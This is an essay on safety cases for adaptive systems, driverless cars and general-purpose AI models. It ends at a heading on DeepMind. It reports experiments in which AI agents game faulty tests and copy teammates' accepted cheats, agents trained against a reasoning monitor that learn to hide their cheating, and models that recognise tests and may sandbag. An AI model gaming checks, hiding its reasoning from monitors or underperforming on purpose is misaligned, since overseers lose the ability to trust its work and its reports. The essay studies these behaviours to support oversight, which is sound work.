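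Steinhardt thought that starting training with cheap, error-prone human reviewers and improving them later could teach a model to fool weak reviewers and then slightly better ones, much as low doses of an antibiotic breed resistant bacteria. He preferred strong oversight from the beginning, because a model would then have to make a large jump to deceive its reviewers.

One objection is that neurons, unlike drivers or companies, have no aims of their own. Steinhardt replied that groups of neurons might come to act as if they did, but this is speculative. His other point, that a model's users adapt to it, is clearly true.

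His argument fits training better than it fits the finished product. Many developers fix a model's weights before they release it. Such a model always computes the same answer from the same text and random numbers, so by itself it is extremely complicated but does not adapt. But the text it receives changes. An AI agent, a model that uses tools and works through a task in many steps, reads files, earlier messages and other agents' work, all of which affect what it does next. A group of fixed models could therefore still adapt.

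We should test by experiment whether complex systems are hard to control, because we can't settle that by definition. If "complex" simply meant "hard to predict", finding that complex systems are hard to control would not be a discovery.

### How cheating spread among fixed models

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports such a test, with 17 experiments and 20,111 agents. Each agent was one working session of a model with fixed weights. It had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests that checked its code was wrong, so every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy particular tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not finish. An agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code that failed or reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the answer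 the faulty test expected.

In teams, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code. Software marked each piece "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, with these results:

| What the agent had seen | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing; it worked alone | 7% |
| An empty record, and a sentence saying that code which passes is accepted | 33% |
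| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked "accepted" | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The sentence about acceptance explains the rise from 7 to 33 per cent. When Vaid gave it to lone agents, 30 of 68 cheated. When he removed it for team agents with an empty record, only 4 of 68 did.

An assessor who tested agents one at a time would badly underestimate cheating in a team, because the shared record creates a common-cause failure among agents that looked independent. If each agent has a 7 per cent chance of cheating, 16 agents should produce about one cheat per round. But there is a 69 per cent chance that at least one agent cheats in the first round. If the software accepts that cheat and 94 per cent of the agents then copy it, the average for the next round is about ten cheats.

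Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. He planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three more rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12 per cent. Cheating did not carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, it did carry over within a single conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of the others.

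These percentages are weak evidence of how often AI teams cheat in ordinary work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and every task had a faulty test. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, but in another study Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. A developer therefore can't assume that a good result applies to the next version or a different team.

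The experiments do support part of Steinhardt's argument, since the groups changed their behaviour while every model in them stayed the same. Vaid also produced much of the effect by showing a planted record to one agent at a time. A developer could use this as a simple test without building a swarm, although someone would first have to think of what to plant.

### Accidents without a broken part

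The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however carefully people run them. The parts of these systems interact in ways that operators can't foresee or quickly understand. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads to the next with little time or slack to intervene. Perrow thought that nuclear power stations had both properties. A university has many unexpected interactions, but people usually have time to correct a mistake in the timetable. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in fairly simple ways.

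Perrow's main example was the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, because the light showed the command to close rather than the valve's position. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Perrow warned that extra safety devices could make matters worse by adding interactions, and he wanted to abandon nuclear power.

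His theory is a useful warning but hard to test, because there is no agreed measure of either property. He also put aircraft in the same category as nuclear plants, and airliners have since become extremely safe. So it must be possible to control such systems, at least when people can learn from many small failures.

Leveson, the critic of safety cases, treats accidents as failures of control. As Dobbe explains her view, a controller, which may be a person, a computer or a regulator, needs a goal, a way to act on the system, feedback about its state, and a model of how it works. Accidents often happen when the controller's model does not match reality, as at Three Mile Island. Reliable parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. For example, a reliable controller can still cause an accident by acting on a wrong model.

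Her method of hazard analysis is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). For the aircraft on the runway, the analyst would begin with the loss to prevent, the aircraft running off the side. The hazard is that it strays too far from the centreline. The analyst would then draw the control loop. The camera sends images to the neural network, the network estimates the aircraft's position, the controller steers, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes new images.

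The analyst then asks how each control action could be unsafe. An invented entry for "steer left" might look like this:

| Type of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | The aircraft drifts right and the controller does not steer left. |
| Unsafe in the circumstances | The aircraft is on the centreline and the controller steers left. |
| Badly timed | The controller steers left only after the aircraft has strayed too far. |
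| Too long or too short | The controller is still steering left after the aircraft has returned to the line. |

The analyst goes round the loop again to find causes. The controller might steer left when the aircraft is already on the line because the network gave it a wrong position. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) shows such a network encountering shadows, a hidden centreline and a runway junction where the painted line stops. The camera, the network and the controller could all be working as specified when the error occurs. The analyst would turn the finding into a constraint, such as "the controller must not steer by the network's estimate when the line is not visible", and the designers might add a monitor that applies the brakes.

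Braking is a control action too, so the analyst has to ask the same four questions about it. Stopping on a runway could be dangerous if another aircraft is about to land. The people who decide when the network disconnects are also controllers, though a fault tree of the steering equipment would probably leave them out. If they receive figures on runway delays but none on near misses, that feedback encourages practical drift.

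The method also explains the cheating in Vaid's teams. The software that labelled the code was a controller with a wrong model, because it treated passing the visible tests as proof of good work. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and warning the team before acceptance. The order matters because, among warned agents, 20 per cent copied an unlabelled cheat but 82 per cent copied one that the software had already accepted.

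STPA doesn't give the probability of an accident, so it can't show by itself that a risk is tolerable. Its results are also only as good as the diagram of the control loop, and an adaptive system can develop connections that aren't in the diagram.

### Looking beyond one organisation

Some adaptive systems have no single owner who could draw the whole loop. McDermid and colleagues at the University of York developed a framework for these systems on behalf of Engineering X, a programme founded by the Royal Academy of Engineering and Lloyd's Register Foundation. The framework has six elements: the causes of complexity, their consequences, the failures of the whole system that may follow, controls during design, controls during operation, and factors that make everything harder to manage. The analyst considers each element at the levels of governance, management and technical work.

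Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Britain and the United States ran short of masks and other protective equipment. Some stockpiles had been depleted, and some emergency contracts were with foreign suppliers whose own countries now needed the equipment. This was a common-cause failure, because the pandemic both created the shortage and stopped those suppliers from relieving it. The US government first rejected masks made to a Chinese standard and then accepted them. Meanwhile, clinicians reused equipment and faced more risk.

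Adaptation also helped. Universities donated equipment, factories changed what they made, and people who couldn't do their normal jobs sewed hospital clothing. A regulator that tried to remove all unplanned behaviour from such a system would have removed these responses too.

The framework makes it easier to see that a technical failure may need a legal or commercial remedy. As McDermid and colleagues acknowledge, it only describes systems so far, and can't predict failures or show which controls would work. They favour modest, continuous changes over large ones, with close observation of the results, because complex systems may respond unexpectedly to any intervention.

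### Keeping the safety case up to date

A traditional safety case supports a decision to put a system into service, and engineers do not expect to revise it often. Denney, Pai and Habli proposed a dynamic safety case, which the operator updates throughout the system's life, in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015). They describe a four-step cycle: identify the doubts in the argument, monitor something measurable that is relevant to each doubt, analyse whether confidence should change, and respond. The response may alter the system, the argument or both.

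Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, derive the monitors from the safety case itself, so that operators don't simply collect whatever data is convenient. For each claim or assumption, they ask what could make it false during operation, how anyone would know, and what result should trigger action. Applied to the runway system, with invented figures, this could give:

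| Assumption | What to monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Runways look like those in the training images. | Images that a separate detector classes as unfamiliar | More than 1 in 1,000 in any week |
| The aircraft steers like the one in the tests. | Maintenance and modification records | Any change to the steering |
| The network disconnects promptly when it is unreliable. | Delay before disconnection | An average above two seconds |

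The third indicator could expose practical drift long before an accident, but it would not measure how much the risk had risen. Denney and colleagues therefore also compare the number of events with the number predicted in the safety case. Suppose the disconnection failed 10 times in 10,000 trials, or once in 1,000. The operator should expect about two failures in the next 2,000 uses. If there are six, Denney and colleagues would add the new results to the old ones, which raises the estimated failure rate to 16 in 12,000, or 1 in 750.

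That calculation is reasonable for a system that has not changed, but it can make an adaptive system look safer than it is, because the first 10,000 trials may not describe the current system. The latest results alone suggest a failure rate of 1 in 333, three times the original. An operator should at least find out whether something has changed before averaging the two periods.

Denney and colleagues also set out what to do next. If the estimated risk of an accident rises but stays below the agreed limit, the operator may accept it or improve the weak safeguard. Above the limit, the operator must stop. If accidents become more common even though every known cause and safeguard is performing as predicted, the analysis is missing something. A dynamic safety case can therefore reveal hazards that nobody listed, but only after some of them have done harm.

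An expiry date on a safety case deals with changes that no monitor would detect. If such changes happen at random and every review finds them, a safety case that expires yearly will have been wrong for an average of six months before anyone notices. Monthly expiry reduces the average to about two weeks but requires twelve times as many reviews. The system should not be allowed to keep running after its safety case expires, because the date would then be only a reminder. Certain events should also cause a safety case to expire. For example, a safety case for an AI agent that works alone should expire when someone connects the agent to a team.

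The operator also needs stop rules, like those for the hydrogen ferry, agreed before money or pride depends on keeping the system running. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the American regulator let the aircraft keep flying, and the second crash came less than five months later. McDermid and colleagues suggest that letting it fly was a failure of regulatory control. A system also becomes harder to withdraw as its surroundings adapt to it. If an airport has scheduled more flights because aircraft leave the runway sooner, switching the software off will cause delays every day, and the pressure to switch it back on will grow. Regular practice at running without the system would keep withdrawal realistic.

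Many of the tools and methods needed to keep an AI system's safety case up to date do not exist yet. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists obstacles including too much incoming evidence, the difficulty of revising an argument automatically when a model's behaviour changes, and the lack of common standards. Buhl and colleagues had already called for research on when and how developers should update a safety case after release. In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) notes that AI agents produce code and other work faster than people can review it, and proposes a measure called invalidation latency, which is roughly how long people and software keep relying on an assumption after it stops being true. A latency of one day may be fine for a runway system whose tyres wear slowly, but it would be far too long for agents that can copy a bad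 idea from one another in minutes.

Automatic updates to the safety case would be quicker, but they need limits. Habli gives two examples of update rules: one deletes a branch of the argument when an assumption behind it fails, and the other sends an engineer an urgent request to inspect the evidence when confidence drops. The second is slower but safer for most purposes, because a program that rewrites the safety case can remove a contradiction that an engineer needed to see.

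### When there is no second chance

All these remedies depend on a warning that people survive. Habli argues that accidents are rarely total surprises, because the information usually existed but was hard to find or had low priority. The Nimrod's burst duct in 2004 is an example. But the important warning is easier to pick out after an accident than beforehand, when it is among hundreds of harmless ones.

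Counting accidents gives almost no protection against a rare catastrophe, for the same reason that test hours provide little evidence about rare software failures. If the operator updates the safety case only after the disaster, people will already have died. Monitoring has to detect earlier stages, such as a safeguard failing when nothing else has gone wrong. That works for an aircraft, which can drift from the centreline many times without leaving the runway, but not for a failure that goes from normal operation to catastrophe in one step, or faster than anyone can respond.

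A system may also adapt to its monitor. Vaid cites experiments by Baker and colleagues in which a second model monitored an AI agent by reading its written reasoning and could detect cheating. When the researchers used the monitor's verdicts in training, agents under strong pressure to score well kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid it. If an indicator improves after such training, the system may be cheating less or hiding it better.

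Small trials help only if the danger appears at a small scale. Vaid's agents rarely cheated when they worked alone, and a developer who gradually added more agents without letting them see each other's work would have learned little about a team that shared its work. If the first failure could be catastrophic, the developer has to show before release that a trial would reveal the danger while it was still small, or that the system lacks the access and authority to cause the catastrophe.

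## What has the safety case for driverless cars shown?

A driverless car seldom endangers more than a few people at once, so developers have been able to introduce these cars one city at a time and learn from their crashes. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Its expansion since then has been the longest public test of a safety case for machine learning.

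### A component without a full specification

Engineers who write safety-critical software normally work out how the software could contribute to each hazard and turn the answers into requirements. They divide these requirements until each one matches a piece of code, then test each piece against its requirement. A reviewer can then trace a hazard to a line of code and back.

A reviewer cannot follow this chain through a component that has learned its task. A small camera image contains about 360,000 pixels, and nobody can write down which combinations of pixels make up a pedestrian. Developers instead collect images that people have labelled, and a training program adjusts a neural network until its answers match the labels. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that the data take the place of a detailed specification.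 No part of the network corresponds to "recognise a person carrying an umbrella", so the reviewer has nothing to trace, and tests can only sample the possible images.

In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) conclude that this leaves gaps in the safety argument that don't arise with conventional safety-critical systems. They propose several extensions to the usual methods, but expect these to close the gaps only partly.

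A requirement can also look complete when it isn't. In 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Investigators found that the software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. The human supervisor was not watching the road.

### Six stages for a pedestrian detector

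Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), at the University of York, published a method for building a safety case for machine learning components, called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). Each of its six stages produces one part of the safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. When SMIRK's radar finds an object that the car will hit in less than four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If the network finds one and two further checks agree, the car brakes as hard as it can.

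The first stage sets the scope. Borg and colleagues limited the system to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 kilometres an hour, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. They identified two hazards. The system might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for something that isn't one, which they call ghost braking. They considered a missed pedestrian more deadly but easier to control, because the driver can still brake, whereas nobody can counteract ghost braking. A driverless car has no driver to step in, so the same analysis would give a different result.

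The second stage turns the hazards into numerical requirements that a developer can test. Within 80 metres, the network had to identify pedestrians with 93 per cent accuracy. Within 50 metres, it could miss no more than 7 per cent of them. In 99 per cent of five-image sequences, it could miss a pedestrian in at most one image.

These targets allow more danger than they seem to, because the network's misses are unlikely to be random. A coat that blends into a hedge in one image will probably do so in the next. At top speed the car covers 80 metres in about four seconds, during which the network processes about 40 images. If it missed a pedestrian in 7 per cent of images at random, it would miss all five images in a sequence of five only about once in 600,000 sequences. But suppose it detects 99 pedestrians out of 100 in every image and never detects the other one. It would meet all three targets,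 and the car would still not brake for one pedestrian in 100. A separate requirement to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance formally rules this out, but only a test with a coat that the network misses would reveal the problem.

Borg and colleagues took the 93 per cent from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked it in their own tests. Paterson and colleagues describe a better starting point, using the example of a network that detects stop signs. They would first ask how many signs a careful and competent driver passes in 1,000 miles and how many of them the driver misses. They would then work out how many images of each sign the network must get right for the car to stop in time. They acknowledge that how to set such precise targets is still an open question.

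The third stage concerns the data, which must be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. SMIRK's pedestrians came from the simulator's catalogue of figures. They were men and women in casual or office clothes, boys in jeans, and male road workers, with no girls. The network also had to learn to ignore boxes, cones, pyramids, spheres and cylinders. Borg and colleagues warned that using a simulator particularly limits the range of these other objects. A network that can distinguish people from simple shapes may still brake for a poster of a person.

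In the fourth stage, the developers train many candidate networks and choose one. A network that misses fewer pedestrians will often produce more ghost braking, so choosing the formula that ranks the candidates involves a decision about safety. Borg and colleagues found that the whole team had to agree on it.

The fifth stage tests the chosen network on data its developers have never used, with extra examples of difficult conditions. Paterson and colleagues suggest adding fog to images until the network fails, then comparing that amount of fog with the worst the car is expected to meet. Mathematical proof can sometimes show that small changes to an image won't change the network's answer, but proof methods can't yet handle many of the networks industry uses.

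In the last stage, engineers put the network into the vehicle and monitor it. The car's computer may store the network's weights less precisely than the developer's machine did, so they have to repeat the tests on that computer. SMIRK also has a second network, which rejects images unlike those in the training data. This reduces ghost braking, but the car also won't brake for a pedestrian who looks too unusual. That may be reasonable with a driver at the wheel, but a driverless car would need another response, such as slowing down.

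AMLAS, a method for building safety cases for machine-learning components, required 34 separate items of evidence even for a scenario with one pedestrian on an empty road. Borg and colleagues published their evidence for anyone to inspect, which is rare. Their work shows that engineers can write a complete safety argument for a learned component, though the evidence covers only performance in a simulator. Paterson and colleagues add that AMLAS has to be combined with methods for assessing the whole vehicle.

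### From the detector to the whole car

The car industry's older safety standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards from parts that malfunction. A detector that misses a pedestrian may be working as designed, so a second standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from functions that are not good enough for the situation. Under this standard, engineers test the dangerous scenarios they know about, then search for unknown ones and estimate how likely the remaining ones are. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI, with guidance on safety requirements for learned components, managing data sets and training, and arguing that the result is safe.

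UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle. It doesn't specify sensors, software or a passing score. It contains long lists of things developers have forgotten, and the developer must deal with each one or explain why it doesn't apply. An independent assessor then checks the case.

UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, measurements tied to particular claims, like the monitors for the runway system. Suppose the safety case claims that the car passes within a metre of a cyclist no more than once in 10,000 overtakes. If the developer counts five such passes in 10,000 overtakes, the claim is probably false, even if nobody has been hurt. An ordinary performance figure, such as the average distance from cyclists, could improve while the rate of close passes got worse.

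Waymo's top-level claim is that its cars pose no unreasonable risk. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes how the company defines hazards and acceptance criteria in separate layers for the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and the running of the service. The Case Credibility Assessment is a further review of whether the argument and evidence deserve trust. After release, staff check whether the cars meet the measures on which managers based their approval, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020).

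Aurora, which began driverless lorry deliveries in Texas in 2025, published its safety case framework in 2021. The framework divides the claim that Aurora's vehicles are acceptably safe into five smaller claims. The vehicle must drive well when everything works, fail safely when something breaks, and cope with misuse and unavoidable events. The company must also keep correcting problems and be trustworthy. The last claim is unusual because it is about the organisation, but the Nimrod case suggests that it belongs in a safety case.

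Both companies have explained the structure of their arguments in much more detail than the evidence for them. An outsider can judge whether Aurora has chosen sensible claims but not whether they are true. The evidence the public can check is therefore mostly the crash record.

### How many miles would be enough?

About 33,000 people died on American roads in 2013, when Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles, according to RAND. That is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were at least as safe.

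The calculation is the one for testing software, with miles in place of hours. If the cars killed people at exactly the human rate, the chance of no deaths in n miles would be

(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ.

For 95 per cent confidence, this has to fall to 0.05, so

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports the same figure. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to drive that many miles. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The developer would also have to keep the software unchanged during the test, since a new version might be better or worse.

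Before release, no company could drive the number of miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed to demonstrate safety, so the decision to remove the human driver had to depend on simulation, track tests, supervised driving and argument. Their figure is more useful for judging what the driving record can show after release.

### What Waymo's record shows

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo publishes this comparison with human drivers:

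| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone killed or seriously injured | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The first row means that Waymo's cars were in about three such crashes, while human drivers would have been in about 58 over the same distance. Waymo counts a crash in this row only after it has the police report, so it may have missed a few. If it had missed three, the reduction would still be about 90 per cent.

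Most of the work in comparing driverless cars with human drivers is estimating how often humans crash. Waymo took police-reported crashes in the areas where it operates and left out motorways. It then gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crowded areas have more crashes. About 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raised the human injury rate to allow for that. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo could not adjust for the time of day.

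The baseline includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics therefore think the comparison mostly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking. The objection is reasonable, but a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, suggests that newer cars explain little of the gap. Waymo's injury claims were 92 per cent below those of all human-driven cars and 90 per cent below those of recent models. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would favour Waymo less, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive. Waymo does use a model of an alert driver in its tests before release.

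The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent American research body that insurers fund, also studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind normally reported to the police than human drivers did, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates of police-reportable crashes as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

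The two analyses give different results for San Francisco. IIHS found a reduction of 35 per cent there, compared with 76 per cent in Phoenix. Waymo's figures for injury crashes show reductions of 90 per cent in San Francisco and 71 per cent in Phoenix. The studies cover different years and kinds of crash, and Waymo gives extra weight to busy districts, which probably accounts for some of the difference. The overall advantage is large enough to remain whichever of these choices is made, but the exact percentage for one city depends on them.

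Waymo's record also partly answers the worry that driverless cars could protect their passengers at the expense of pedestrians. Its cars were in seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected from human drivers. The smallest improvement was in rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with 169 expected. In many of these, another vehicle hit the Waymo. *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study, found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often.

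Cars with a good average safety record can still drive negligently, which Koopman and Widen wanted developers to rule out separately. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses whose warning lights were on. Nobody was hurt, so these incidents did not appear in the injury figures, but a human driver who did the same would have broken the law.

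The evidence about deaths is much weaker. At the national rate for human drivers, about three people would have died over Waymo's 271 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's test, and Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. The Waymo wasn't at fault, but the human rate also counts deaths regardless of fault. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths alone, and doesn't publish a separate count of them.

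A 95 per cent fall in serious crashes makes a fall in deaths very likely, since the same speeds and forces cause both. Waymo also simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, replacing one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. But a driverless car could avoid nearly all the usual crashes and still have a rare fault of its own that kills people. The total also combines many software versions. The fleet drove about 50 million miles between Waymo's last two reports, and cars no safer than the average driver would have a 58 per cent chance of covering that distance without a death.

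Waymo relies on the safety case, which it completes before release, rather than these figures to show that its cars are safe enough. It then uses the crash record to check the safety case's prediction. So far the prediction has held up well, but there is no similar fleet without a safety case to compare with Waymo's.

### The Cruise collision

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. In April 2023 it reported that its cars, in their first million driverless miles, had 54 per cent fewer collisions than human drivers.

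On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but ran into her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car then pulled over, as its designers intended after a minor collision. It dragged the woman, who was underneath, about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

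The first impact may have been unavoidable for any driver. The car then dragged the woman because it was designed on the assumption that a car should get out of traffic after a crash. That is usually right, because a stationary car in a busy road is a hazard. But the safety argument needed an exception for when someone is under the car, and a sensor or rule that could detect this. Even an excellent pedestrian detector would not have been enough, because the car had detected the woman and then lost track of her. A hazard workshop that considered only events up to the impact would also have missed the danger.

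Cruise then made the consequences much worse by not reporting the crash fully. By the next morning its staff knew that the car had dragged her. They showed regulators video of the collision but didn't point out the dragging, and the company's first written report to the federal regulator left it out. Reporters saw a version of the video that ended before the dragging. On 24 October California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a crash. It later admitted submitting a false report and paid a criminal fine of $500,000. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business.

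The recall fixed the software fault within weeks. Trust was harder to restore, because regulators rely on the developer for nearly all their evidence. If a company leaves out the worst few seconds of one crash, regulators have reason to doubt the rest of its safety case. Aurora's claim to be a trustworthy company is therefore important, but a company's own word is weaker evidence for that claim than for any other.

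### What the law requires

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company that seeks approval for a self-driving vehicle commits a criminal offence if it gives false safety information or withholds information it had to provide. The company, rather than the person in the driving seat, is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. Ministers must set safety principles that aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver, which is stricter than the average human driver Waymo uses as its benchmark. The government planned to allow small commercial pilots from 2026 and to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027.

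In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving for the many countries that approve vehicles under UN rules. The draft would require a manufacturer to present a safety case, let auditors examine how it manages safety, and report on the vehicles after they enter service.

The United States relies more on oversight after release. Manufacturers traditionally certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which contain little about how software should drive. The federal regulator can investigate defects and seek recalls, and states decide who may operate on their roads, as California did with Cruise.

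Since 2021 companies have had to report crashes of automated vehicles to the federal regulator, but not how far the vehicles drive. IIHS could therefore calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. IIHS researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate reports and judge, for each of 736 crashes, whether a person would have reported it to the police. They judged that about 22 per cent would have been reported. They said this method would be unsustainable as fleets grow, and IIHS's president, David Harkey, said the data were not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

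## What arguments have been made that a general-purpose AI model is safe?

Safety cases for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, have to rely on argument far more than Waymo's does. Waymo's cars do one job in a limited number of cities, and anyone can compare their crashes with those of human drivers. A general-purpose model has uses that its developer never listed in advance, and the safety cases mostly concern catastrophes that have not happened.

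Developers took up the idea in 2024. Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed several arguments that a developer might use. In August AISI, a British government institute that tests advanced AI, said it would sketch safety cases for models more capable than any that then existed, focusing on loss of human control. It added that nobody yet understood AI safety well enough to write a complete one. By then Anthropic's outline of rules for its future models included an "affirmative case" for their safety, and Google DeepMind's rules called for a safety case with checks by a red team, people who try to break the safeguards.

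In October, Buhl and colleagues explained how safety cases would fit with the safety frameworks that 16 companies had by then promised to publish. A framework, such as OpenAI's, is a company's general policy, while a safety case is about one system and must also explain why a model that stays below the framework's thresholds is safe enough.

### Inability, safeguards and choice

Buhl and colleagues describe arguments that an AI model is not capable of causing a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent one, or that the model would not use its capabilities to cause one. A bank can have similar reasons to trust a new clerk near its vault: she may not know how to open it, the vault may need two keys and have a guard at the door, or she may be honest.

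An inability argument suits the least capable models. In an example by Buhl and colleagues, the developer first defines unacceptable risk as at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year that the model causes an event that kills 1,000 or more people. This is 100 times stricter than HSE's limit for industrial sites when that limit is scaled up to the same number of deaths. Experts then decide which capabilities the model would need to cause such an event, and the developer tests whether the model has them.

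An inability argument still requires measuring a very small risk. A model that can't do something won't do it even once in 10 million years, but no set of tests makes anyone 99.99999 per cent sure that the model can't do it.

People also improve a model after its release by finding better prompts and connecting it to new tools. The example therefore includes a buffer for a year of such improvements, and the developer has to write a new safety case once the improvements exceed it. The buffer is a kind of safety margin, but the developer has to forecast what other people will invent in order to set its size.

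A developer that accepts that its model could do serious harm can argue that safeguards make the harm unlikely enough. The evidence often includes a red team's failed attempt to defeat those safeguards. AISI points out that the developer then also has to show that the team was capable and had good reason to try hard, since an unskilled team's failure is not reassuring.

The safeguards also have to be switched on. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges, a count that includes harmless ones. Even a skilled red team would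 have missed the gap if it had tested only the public version of the models.

An argument about the model's choices depends on the model's alignment, meaning how well its aims match what its developer intended. As evidence, the developer can describe how it trained the model and how the model behaved in a wide range of situations. But a model with bad aims could still behave well in tests, just as a thief who wants a job as a bank clerk will be honest at the interview. Good aims are also only a partial defence against misuse, because the model may still help a person who hides what they are doing.

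### Why inability arguments weaken

AISI thought in 2024 that capability tests were enough to rule out certain severe risks from the models of the time, but that much more capable models might need other arguments. If a model fails a test that is easier than causing a harm, that is good evidence that it can't cause the harm. If a student can't add fractions, his teacher can safely conclude that he can't do calculus. Once he can, the test no longer rules out calculus, and she needs a harder one.

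In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. According to METR, the model had done so well on most tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer rule much out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

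That is a small sample. Even if 17 per cent of all staff thought a model could do their work, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that 16 randomly chosen employees would all say it could not (0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05). METR also criticised the survey's framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before it could do all of that research itself.

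METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of further evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. But a developer needs convincing evidence before it releases a model.

A low score is also harder to interpret if the model can recognise a test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's models sometimes recognised tests and changed their behaviour. A model could "sandbag", or do badly on purpose, because a person told it to or for a reason of its own, such as improving its chances of release. Anthropic is trying to make its tests more realistic, but acknowledges that its methods for measuring whether models recognise them are imperfect.

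### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

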